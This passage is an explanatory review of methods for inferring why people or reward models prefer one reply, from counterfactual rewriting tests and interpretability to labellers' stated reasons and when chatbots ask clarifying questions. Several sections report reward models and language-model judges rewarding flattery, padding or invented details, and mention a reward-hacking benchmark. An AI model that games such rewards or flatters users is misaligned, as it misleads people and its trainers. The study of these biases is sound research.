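Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten routes and compared the results with those of a Bayesian program that reasoned optimally about the same routes. When the system used GPT-4o, its probabilities correlated with the program's at 0.94, and the correlation was at least 0.55 with every model. Without the system, no model's answers had a statistically significant correlation with the program's. The team had no human answers for this task, so the results measure how closely the system follows its theory of choice,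 not whether that theory describes people.

The example closest to a real user is Alice, an office worker played by another language model. She likes Thai and Indian food, among other things, but eats what she wants in only one of four scenes. In the others, illness, her location or a lack of options determines the meal. Direct prompting gave a combined probability of 62% to explanations in which Alice prefers plain or comfort food, and 5% to the two that named Thai and Indian food. The system gave those two 37%. A preference model should make this correction, but the result comes from a single invented story.

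On questions about what someone searching a flat was looking for, the system raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 34% to 68%, compared with 74% for people. When the searcher had a false belief about where things were, accuracy rose only from 43% to 47%, compared with 77% for people.

### Inferring the request from the reply

The FLIP method also reasons backwards, but from a reply to the request behind it. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, designed it for small language models, which are cheap to run but poor at judging quality. The model sees only the reply and guesses the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The reward is the overlap in words between the guess and the real instruction:

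reward = 2 × shared words / (words in the guess + words in the real instruction).

Suppose a user writes "Name the animal that symbolises the United States" and the reply describes pandas. The model might predict that the instruction was "Name the animal that symbolises China". The real instruction has eight words, the predicted one has six, and they share five, so the reward is (2 × 5)/(8 + 6), or 0.71. Counting shared words can therefore reward a wrong reply more than a correct one. The reply about pandas loses less than a third of the maximum reward, while a correct reply would get no reward if the model predicted "Which creature represents America?"

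In the main test, 13 small models picked the best of four replies, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares FLIP with the best of three ways of asking the same models to judge the replies directly.

| Type of question | Direct judging | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |

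Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 79.6%, but this is relative to judges that mostly did worse than chance. FLIP itself averaged 34.5%, and it scored far above chance only on questions about staying on topic. On those questions, it improved three large commercial models by less than two points each. As a reward for training a language model, FLIP raised average benchmark scores by about one point more than direct judging did. The team left out questions that a chatbot should refuse, because a good refusal doesn't carry out the instruction.

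FLIP can penalise some replies that would impress an ordinary judge. If a reply adds material nobody asked for, the guessed instruction may include a request for it and so overlap less with the real one. But FLIP only checks whether a reply addresses the request. It keeps only the most likely instruction and does not model why a labeller preferred one reply to another, so it has no way to discount flattery. An honest review of a business plan and a flattering one would both suggest that the user had asked for an opinion on the plan, so FLIP would probably score them about equally.

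### From puzzles to real verdicts

The collider results show that many language models can explain away a cause when they are given the possible causes, told that these are independent and asked for a probability. A model judging preference pairs gets none of this help. It has to think of the rival motives itself, and they may be correlated, for example if people who want reassurance also care less about accuracy. Dettki and colleagues call it an open question how well such laboratory tasks capture reasoning under real uncertainty.

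Evidence also suggests that this ability does not automatically carry over to judging replies. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured agreeable replies far more often than people did. However, they were asked to pick the better reply, not to explain a person's choice. A developer who wants a judge to discount motives should probably ask it explicitly to explain the choice and to consider each motive separately, as the restaurant system does.

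None of these experiments tested whether a judge's written reasons produced its verdict, so the reasons may not show which motive it credited. GPT-4o discounted on the collider puzzle even when it could reply only with a number, so an explanation added afterwards could describe the discounting accurately without having caused it. On the 47 choices, writing out the reasoning changed GPT-4o's answers a great deal, so the text probably affected the verdict. It could still have left out other influences, such as the order of the options, which Liu and colleagues shuffled in case it affected the answers.

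The restaurant system is easier to check because its final probabilities are calculated from the written ones, so a reader can see which estimate made Japanese food the most likely explanation. But a language model produces those estimates, and what influenced them is as hard to know as with any other judge. If a judge's stated reason for choosing a reply is its accuracy, a developer can test this by removing the flattery from the reply and seeing whether the verdict changes.

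## Testing an attribution by changing one feature at a time

Unlike a judge that writes out its reasons, an ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so the developer has to come up with the possible reasons and then test them. The test has five steps:

1. Take two replies that the reward model has scored, and name a feature that might explain the gap, such as flattery.
2. Rewrite the lower-scoring reply to add the feature, changing as little else as possible.
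3. Rewrite the higher-scoring reply to remove the feature.
4. Score both rewrites with the same reward model.
5. Accept the explanation only if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

Each reply and its rewritten copy form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Rewriting can separate features that nearly always occur together in a dataset, which is hard to do with regression.

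Suppose a reward model scores two reviews of a business plan. It gives 3.0 points to reply A, which is longer, more accurate and more flattering, and 1.0 point to reply B. These scores are invented. The developer suspects that flattery explains the difference and tests it first, then tests length and accuracy.

| Feature | Reply B after adding it | Reply A after removing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
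| Flattery | 1.0 → 0.9 | 3.0 → 2.8 | Fails |
| Length | 1.0 → 1.9 | 3.0 → 2.2 | Passes |
| Accuracy | 1.0 → 1.4 | 3.0 → 2.5 | Passes |

Flattery fails the test because adding compliments to B lowered its score slightly. A developer who had only cut the compliments from A would have seen its score drop by 0.2 and attributed the drop to flattery, though the cause might have been the abrupt opening that the cut left. Length and accuracy both pass, which is possible because a score can depend on several features at once. The size of the changes is more informative than whether a feature passes. Length changes the score by about 0.85 points here and accuracy by about 0.45, so length accounts for more of A's lead.

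A feature can also fail the test and still affect the score. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any reply that looks thorough, and either length or headings is enough to make it look thorough. If reply A has both and reply B has neither, lengthening B adds two points, but shortening A changes nothing because the headings remain, so length fails the test. When adding a feature raises the score but removing it doesn't lower it, the developer should try removing it together with its likely substitutes.

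### A fixed list of attributes

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Jiang, Bewley and colleagues used an earlier form of this test. They listed 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identified the relevant words in a reply and rewrote the text around them to make the winning reply worse or the losing reply better. They called a rewrite a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it did not.

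The method can show that two reward models prefer the same reply for different reasons. Two DeBERTa models from OpenAssistant favoured a reply that declined to give out private information about a phone number. With the first model, all five of the most damaging edits reversed the preference, including one that made the reply less assertive. With the second, which had trained on harmlessness data, only two of the five reversed it. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis.

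Whether a preference flips depends on how far apart the replies' scores were before the change. In the invented example, lengthening B raises its score to 1.9, still below A's 3.0, so length would not count as a counterfactual. It would have counted if A had started at 1.5. A semifactual may also have moved the score in the wrong direction, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They found reversals for both replies in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short replies, but in only 33% on a dataset of much longer ones. Testing a fixed list of features also can't reveal a preference for a feature that isn't on the list.

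### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with a small language model that proposes its own explanations. The explainer receives a prompt, two replies, and which one the reward model scored higher. It writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for the difference in scores, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

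The explainer learned in two stages. First, it imitated explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 scored pairs. Then it wrote several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the team put these through the two-way test. A language model discarded any explanation whose behaviour wasn't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring reply. It also marked the phrases that showed the behaviour, so that the rewriting model could edit only those. For each pair, the team matched the explanations that passed both halves of the test with an equal number that did not, then used direct preference optimisation to train the explainer to favour those that passed.

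The team tested the method on three reward models, using 300 new pairs and three explanations per pair. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both halves of the test. The last two columns show the results for a four-billion-parameter explainer.

| Reward model | Attributes from the fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation only | Explainer after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
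| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Training on the test results helped with every reward model, but more than half of the explanations still named a difference that did not move the score as expected in both directions. On FsfairX, the trained explainer nearly always described a real difference between the replies. When another language model read each description and picked the reply that fitted it better, it chose the higher-scoring reply 92% of the time. A developer who spots a difference between two replies and assumes it explains the score is therefore likely to be wrong often.

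The pass rates are harder to interpret, because any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass by chance, and the team did not measure how often irrelevant edits pass. Some true explanations probably failed because the rewrite was clumsy. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy, since all of them were given the same test, but the trained explainer had an advantage because it had been trained on this test. The test favours features that would raise almost any reply's score over the feature that decided a particular pair.

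### Six biases and an attempt to remove them

He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for unwanted preferences in RM-Mistral-7B. They ran it on 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both halves of the test and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. Another language model sorted the surviving explanations into six biases. They illustrated these biases with a question about how accurate a system would be after an update. The plain answer is about 70%.

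| Bias | Change to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the same point in other words |
| Prestige style | Uses more formal wording |
| Mirroring | Repeats details that the user supplied |
| Broadening | Mentions related measures nobody asked about |
| Decisiveness | Says the user "should" expect 70%, not "can" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

To reduce such biases, the team had GPT-4o insert them into losing replies from an existing preference dataset. They kept a pair only if a second check confirmed that the winning reply was still better and didn't show the bias. This produced between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model. The team mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model further on the mix. They trained a control version on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

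| Test of resistance to bias | Reward model | Original | Control | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench | RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench | Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench | RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Skywork | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

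Ordinary pairs alone produced 60–70% of each improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they raised FsfairX and RM-Mistral four to five points above their controls. They did little for Skywork on either test. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than two points.

All the targeted pairs put the bias in the losing reply, so a reward model could learn to penalise the feature rather than just stop rewarding it. This would be a particular problem for quantified uncertainty, because users often need to know how sure an answer is. Fein and colleagues suspected a similar overcorrection in the reward models that penalised padding. Ties with a randomly chosen winner, like those Moya and colleagues used, carry less of this risk. Repeating the two-way test on the retrained models would show whether they had stopped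 rewarding each feature or begun to penalise it.

### When a rewrite changes more than the feature

One example in *RewardExplainer* uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" to test whether answering directly before giving any background raises a reply's score. The lower-scoring reply was confused and at one point described cattle as having wings. Adding a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but also made its answer clear and correct. The higher-scoring reply was already correct, and its score fell from 7.1 to 5.8 after a rewrite that mainly moved the answer to after the explanation. This 1.3-point drop is the better estimate of the effect of directness, because the facts stayed nearly the same.

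Rewriting models also tidy up text when nobody has asked them to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whichever feature they had told it to change. A rewrite may therefore score higher than the original because it is cleaner. Their solution is to rewrite the reply twice, the second time reversing the first change, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both are now tidy, so the effect of tidying cancels out. For a reply that lacks the feature,

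effect = score(feature added) − score(feature added, then removed).

For a reply that has it,

effect = score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed).

The final estimate is the average over many replies.

One of their examples is a short, carelessly typed answer about how shooting games evolved. The reward model ArmoRM, whose scores tend to differ by only a few hundredths of a point, gave it 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. But when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147. By this measure, the extra length added 0.007, and about four fifths of the apparent gain came from something else, probably GPT-4o's tidying of the writing.

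Reber and colleagues also checked the method in a case where they knew the right answer. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. Comparing average scores and using single rewrites both produced a false penalty for vowels, which grew as the team added more errors. Double rewriting kept the estimate near zero. When the team applied the method to leading reward models of the time, they found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages had suggested. They concluded that length bias in reward models may be largely an artefact of how researchers had measured it.

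The correction assumes that the unintended changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under test. The first assumption is less likely to hold for length, because lengthening a reply means finding something to add and shortening it means choosing what to drop. Some replies also have no sensible opposite. For example, when a neutral question about folding clothes was rewritten between positive and negative sentiment and back, it became a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

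He and colleagues used single rewrites, though they told the rewriting model to leave existing errors alone. Testing in both directions also gives some protection against the effects of tidying. Suppose tidying adds 0.5 points to any reply and the feature is worth 0.2. Adding the feature raises the score by 0.7, but removing it also raises the score, by 0.3, so the feature fails the test. A worthless feature would also fail, because the score would rise by 0.5 each time. Uniform tidying therefore hides small real effects but doesn't create false ones. Half the difference between the two changes, (0.7 − 0.3)/2, recovers the true value of 0.2. The protection weakens if one reply is much less tidy than the other, because tidying then affects their scores unequally.

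The measured effect of a feature also depends on which language model rewrites the reply. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models from three companies make the same changes to the same replies. The resulting changes in a Skywork reward model's scores correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53 between any two rewriting models. If the rewriting models' errors were independent, about half of the variation came from the rewriting model rather than the feature or the reply. Whether the score rises or falls after a single rewrite is therefore weak evidence, and a developer should average over many replies and more than one rewriting model.

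The average should also cover the kinds of prompt that users send. In the same study, formatting replies as lists added 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts but 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide.

### Tests inside the model

A developer can also examine the network instead of changing the text. The last step of most reward models computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's final internal activity. That activity is the sum of what each component has added along the way, so the developer can divide the score exactly among the components, which is a form of attribution. Alternatively, in activation patching, the developer replaces a component's activity on the winning reply with its activity on the losing one, lets the rest of the network run, and records how much the score changes.

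In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the two methods on two reward models with 64 components each. If the components with the most points were also the ones that changed the score most when altered, the two rankings would have a correlation near 1.

| Topic of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
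| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution gave the most points to components in the last three layers, with 5.6 for the last. Patching those components had almost no effect. The largest changes came from patching components in the first two layers, and the biggest was 30 points. Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, since other routes through the network can make up for a late component but not for an early one. The same problem occurred in text with the reply that kept its score because it still had headings.

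Each correlation in the table comes from a single preference pair, so the comparison covers only six pairs. The 64 components are not independent observations either, because they belong to one network processing one pair. The results show that the two methods can disagree badly, but not how often they do or whether patching gives the right answer. The average gap between the two replies in the Skywork helpfulness set was only 6.4 points, so a change of 30 points probably means that the swap disrupted the network, not that it located the preference. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.097) between patching and a faster approximation of it in one robot-control model, and warns that how well they agree depends on the model.

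Both methods identify components rather than features a person would recognise. Learning that a late layer contributed 5.6 points doesn't tell a developer whether it was responding to accuracy or to flattery. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of more readable features, such as ethical considerations or calculations. A developer can set one feature's weight to zero and see exactly how each score changes, without rewriting any text. Altering the weights of some safety-related features changed scores substantially on the targeted data and very little elsewhere. But GPT-4o named the features by reading passages that activated them, so a name may be wrong or incomplete. Rewriting text can also introduce errors, but anyone can read the two versions and see what changed.

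### Putting the same pairs to people

These tests measure what a reward model rewards, not what people wanted. To check whether the model in the invented example credits length correctly, the developer would have to ask people to choose between reply B and its lengthened copy. The model scores the copy 0.9 points higher, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 71% of people will choose it. If about 71% do, the model credits length correctly. If people split evenly, it has credited length for choices that had some other explanation.

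Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people. They counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and Claude did not. Ten of the 17 candidate features met both conditions in the final test, including triple spaces between words in replies to political questions. In a separate check, adding details about events that never happened raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but Claude preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

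Hardly anyone wants triple spaces, so a language model is probably a safe substitute for human judges of that feature. It is a much worse substitute for judging flattery, because such models are biased towards agreeable replies, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found. For flattery, and any other feature that people might reasonably want, the developer needs people to judge the same rewritten pairs.

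## Asking people what they meant

When people judge rewritten pairs, the developer learns only which reply they picked, unless it also asks them why. A stated reason is strong evidence of a motive only if people without that motive seldom claim it. In the business plan example, the choice of reply A alone gave a probability of 0.67 that the labeller wanted accuracy. If labellers who wanted accuracy give it as their reason 80% of the time, and the others give it 20% of the time, then hearing that reason raises the probability to 0.89. But if labellers who only wanted flattery claim accuracy just as often, perhaps because it sounds more respectable, the probability stays at 0.67.

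### Turning reasons into named dimensions

*From Weights to Words* starts from reasons that a language model suggests. In its experiments, an embedding describes each option with 4,096 numbers, and the method replaces these with a few that have names:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons for choosing each side.
2. It groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into dimensions, such as humour and emotional depth for films, or privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas.
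3. It judges which of two options scores higher on a dimension, for many pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

The preference model then learns one weight for each direction and uses nothing else. A language model is unlikely to suggest alphabetical order as a reason for choosing Brown over Penn State, so it gets no direction of its own.

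People can also correct the inferences. After each choice, the interface picks three dimensions on which the two options differed strongly and turns each difference into a statement about the person, such as that they love intense action. Someone who picked an action comedy for the jokes can remove that statement. They do the explaining away themselves, because they know the humour was reason enough for their choice.

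If w is the list of weights and s is the list implied by the person's edits, the final fit minimises

loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × (length of w)² + (μ/2) × (distance from w to s)².

The setting μ determines how far the edits can pull the weights away from what the choices alone suggest.

### What people endorsed and what predicted their choices

The paper reports two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. One group did nothing else, and for this group the researchers compared ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the same embedding. A second group also affirmed or removed each inference, and a third set each one to one of five levels. For these two groups, the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with and without the edits.

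| Comparison | Accuracy gain, dilemmas | Accuracy gain, films | Liking for summary, dilemmas | Liking for summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | – | – |
| Affirming or removing against no edits | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Setting a level against no edits | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Accuracy here is measured on choices left out of the fit. The last two columns come from a six-point scale on which positive numbers indicate a preference for the summary based on edits. Every result in the table except the −0.7 is statistically significant.

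The gain from named dimensions over ten random directions is large and appeared in both experiments, but random directions are a weak baseline. The ten directions along which the options vary most are a stronger one. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so on films the reasons may have helped mainly by picking out ways in which films differ a lot.

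Affirming and removing statements may have failed on films because people could not reverse a statement. Someone who dislikes action films could remove the claim that they love them, but could not say that they dislike them. That can't be the whole explanation, because this cruder form of editing produced the larger gain on dilemmas. Edits helped most after only a few choices, and the versions with and without edits converged as people made more choices.

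People who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary and rated the edited model's prediction for another pair of films as more accurate, even though their edits did not improve accuracy. The same mismatch between ratings and accuracy probably affected the group that set levels. Participants saw summaries made with settings fixed before the experiment, and with those settings neither kind of editing significantly improved accuracy on films. The 2.6-point gain appeared only after the researchers tuned the settings.

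Participants had just helped to write these descriptions of themselves, and the interface had suggested a level for each statement. Their approval shows that they found the descriptions appealing, not that the model had attributed the right motives to them. To check whether a model has inferred motives correctly, a developer needs to test the inference on choices that weren't used to produce it.

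The method is less developed for chatbots. The paper also derived 15 dimensions for language models' replies, but didn't test them on people, and they captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for the ten film dimensions. They include conciseness, clarity and depth, but not accuracy. A preference model limited to these dimensions could reward accuracy only by using another quality as a proxy for it, which is the mistake that the reasons were supposed to prevent.

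### Using a reason to direct credit

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the labeller's stated reason during training. In its example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the training pairs, so the labeller's choices fit a preference for red just as well as a preference for size. A reason such as "the cube is larger" indicates that the labeller chose by size.

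Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's movements. It then splits the reward for each movement into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. In the stricter of its two versions, the main terms of the loss are

loss = −log σ(gap along the reason) + λ × (gap in the remainder)²,

where each gap is the chosen movement's reward minus the rejected one's. The first term trains the stated reason to account for the choice. The second penalises the model if anything else also favours the chosen movement. Applied to the business plan, "because it is more accurate" would hold down the credit for length and flattery. The labeller names a sufficient cause, and its rivals lose credit for that pair.

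In the main test, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the right movement higher.

| Training data | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, reasons for 25% of pairs | 78% | 94% |
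| Both tasks, reasons for every pair | 82% | 94% |

Even with 75% of the reasons missing, the method kept most of its advantage. Hwang and colleagues compare the 78% with the 54% in the first row, but the 60% in the second row is the better baseline because that model also learned from both tasks. Adding reasons helped more than adding choices. With 200 pairs per task and a reason for each, the reward model scored 73% on picking up, compared with 69% when it had 2,000 pairs without reasons.

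The gains were less consistent in other tests. When the model trained on four tasks at once, reasons raised accuracy on picking up from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%. On a new task that shared some of its reasons with the training tasks, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%.

The strict version assumes that only the stated reason affected the choice. A looser version lets the rest differ between the two movements, as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the gap. The looser version did better when the pairs had a variety of reasons and a misleading background colour, scoring 79% and 90% on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version.

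Software, not people, generated every preference and reason in these experiments, and in the cube tests the reason was always true. The results therefore show how much a correct reason helps. If a labeller was swayed by flattery but cited accuracy, this loss would train the model to wrongly attribute the preference to accuracy.

### What people leave unsaid

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also learns from the features people leave out when they explain a preference. Suppose somebody prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one and mentions only the colour. The method infers that weight didn't matter, and adds a pair in which a light green mushroom is preferred to a heavy red one. The preferred mushroom is now heavier in one pair and lighter in the other, so the model learns no preference about weight. If the mushrooms differ on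 six features and the person names one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one comparison into 32.

Peng and colleagues ask people to choose between mushrooms and also to say which is better on individual features. In simulations, using both kinds of answer produced an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than using choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. The method also worked with real descriptions of flight preferences, after GPT-4 had identified which features each description mentioned.

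In a study of 36 people, the answers again produced better reward models than comparisons alone. Participants who described the important features were no more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers had also told participants which features to value and taught them to calculate the scores. Participants could therefore take their reasons from the instructions, which is much easier than working out why they like something.

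People may also leave something unsaid because they take it for granted. A labeller may mention only that a reply was friendlier because both replies were accurate and accuracy didn't seem worth mentioning. A model would be badly mistaken to infer from this that accuracy never matters. Peng and colleagues guard against this mistake by swapping only values that appear in the pair, so two accurate replies stay accurate. The protection fails if the friendlier reply was also more accurate and the labeller didn't say so. The researchers acknowledge that the swap is also difficult with text, because a property such as toxicity can't easily be moved from one reply to another.

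### How far to trust a stated reason

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware that something influenced them. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They described differences in the stockings instead.

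In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a related test with chatbot replies. Fifty people chose between pairs of replies and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had picked a reply about how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus. They praised the swapped-in reply, which called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

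The swaps show that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of someone's true reason. They don't show that people are wrong about their reasons for the choices they did make. The page displayed only one reply, so some participants may have forgotten which text they had picked. Some of their explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped reply, which suggests that they remembered part of their reasoning.

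Early critics of the pessimistic view objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and argued that psychologists should study when people can report them. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, Hurlburt (1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon, who defended some uses of verbal reports, as typical of how polarised the subject had become.

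In a more recent reply, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they had given to each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of participants also gave an entirely correct description of how they chose, two to three times as many as guessing would produce. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

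Both sets of findings can be right. People do not expect to care about the position of a pair of stockings, whereas the newer studies asked about attributes that were plainly part of the choice. Labellers can therefore probably report how they traded accuracy against brevity, but not whether they were swayed by which reply came first. This fits the earlier finding that labellers' written reasons matched the features of a pair well above chance. A developer can ask labellers to rate the importance of listed features while both replies are still on screen, and can measure influences such as order by varying them at random.

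### When to ask and when to act

A chatbot can ask what a user wants before it replies, but each question takes the user's time. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a standard rule from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected value of the best reply after the answer − expected value of the best reply now − cost of asking.

The chatbot should ask the question with the highest net value, and should act if no question has a positive one.

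Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an opinion on a business plan. There is a 0.7 chance that they want frank criticism and a 0.3 chance that they want encouragement before a pitch. A reply is worth 1 if it suits their motive and 0 if it doesn't, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Giving criticism without asking is worth 0.7 on average. Asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if the user's answer makes their motive clear, so the chatbot should ask. If the chance that they want criticism is 0.95, giving it without asking is worth 0.95 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the chatbot shouldn't ask. The two options are equally good when that chance is 0.9.

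Users can also misreport what they want, so the table includes answers that are right only 85% or 75% of the time, regardless of the user's motive.

| Chance of the likelier motive | Act now | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 85% of the time | Ask, answer right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the answer is less reliable than the chatbot's own guess, the chatbot does best to keep its guess, so asking only loses 0.1. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if the answer's reliability exceeds the probability of the more likely motive by more than 0.1.

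Asking is more useful when the stakes are higher. If the right reply were worth 10 and asking still reduced the value by 0.1, asking would be worth 9.9 if the answer were reliable, compared with 9.5 for acting on a guess with a 0.95 chance of being right. Acting can be better when the user can easily correct a mistake. If the right reply is worth 1 and having to correct an unsuitable reply reduces the value by 0.2, acting on a guess with a 0.7 chance of being right is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, compared with 0.9 for asking.

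In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, without any extra training. A language model lists things the user might want and judges how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers and corrections to estimate whether it should ask or act. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

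In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the system needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it, while the other methods needed more. Extra reasoning did not replace an explicit comparison. With an ordinary prompting method, GPT-5.4 mini asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning settings. All the users were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list tests with real users as a next step.

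### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. A small language model then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded the model according to the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. Training made almost no difference when the model could ask no questions, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing.

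In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering a model's questions for as long as they liked. Their images moved about twice as far towards the target with the trained model as with the untrained one, though both improvements were small. With the trained model, they also finished sooner and answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers.

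The model had learned what to ask better than when to stop. In simulations where it could decide when to stop, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points fewer of the hidden details. In the human study, the participants decided when to stop. They also had the target picture in front of them and could look up any answer, unlike a user who hasn't decided what they want from a business plan.

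Other recent methods directly train models to decide whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) compares runs that start from the same point in a conversation. In some, the model asks about a particular item, such as a travel date, and in others it continues as it normally would. The difference in reward is the value of asking, which the method re-estimates throughout training because a question becomes less useful once the model has learned to ask it unprompted.

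*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for how informative a question is and another for the decision to ask. Without the second reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests, and the share of its clarifying turns that failed roughly doubled, often because it answered its own question without waiting for the user. Developers who reward good questions could undo the effect by also training on thumbs ratings, which tend to penalise clarifying questions.
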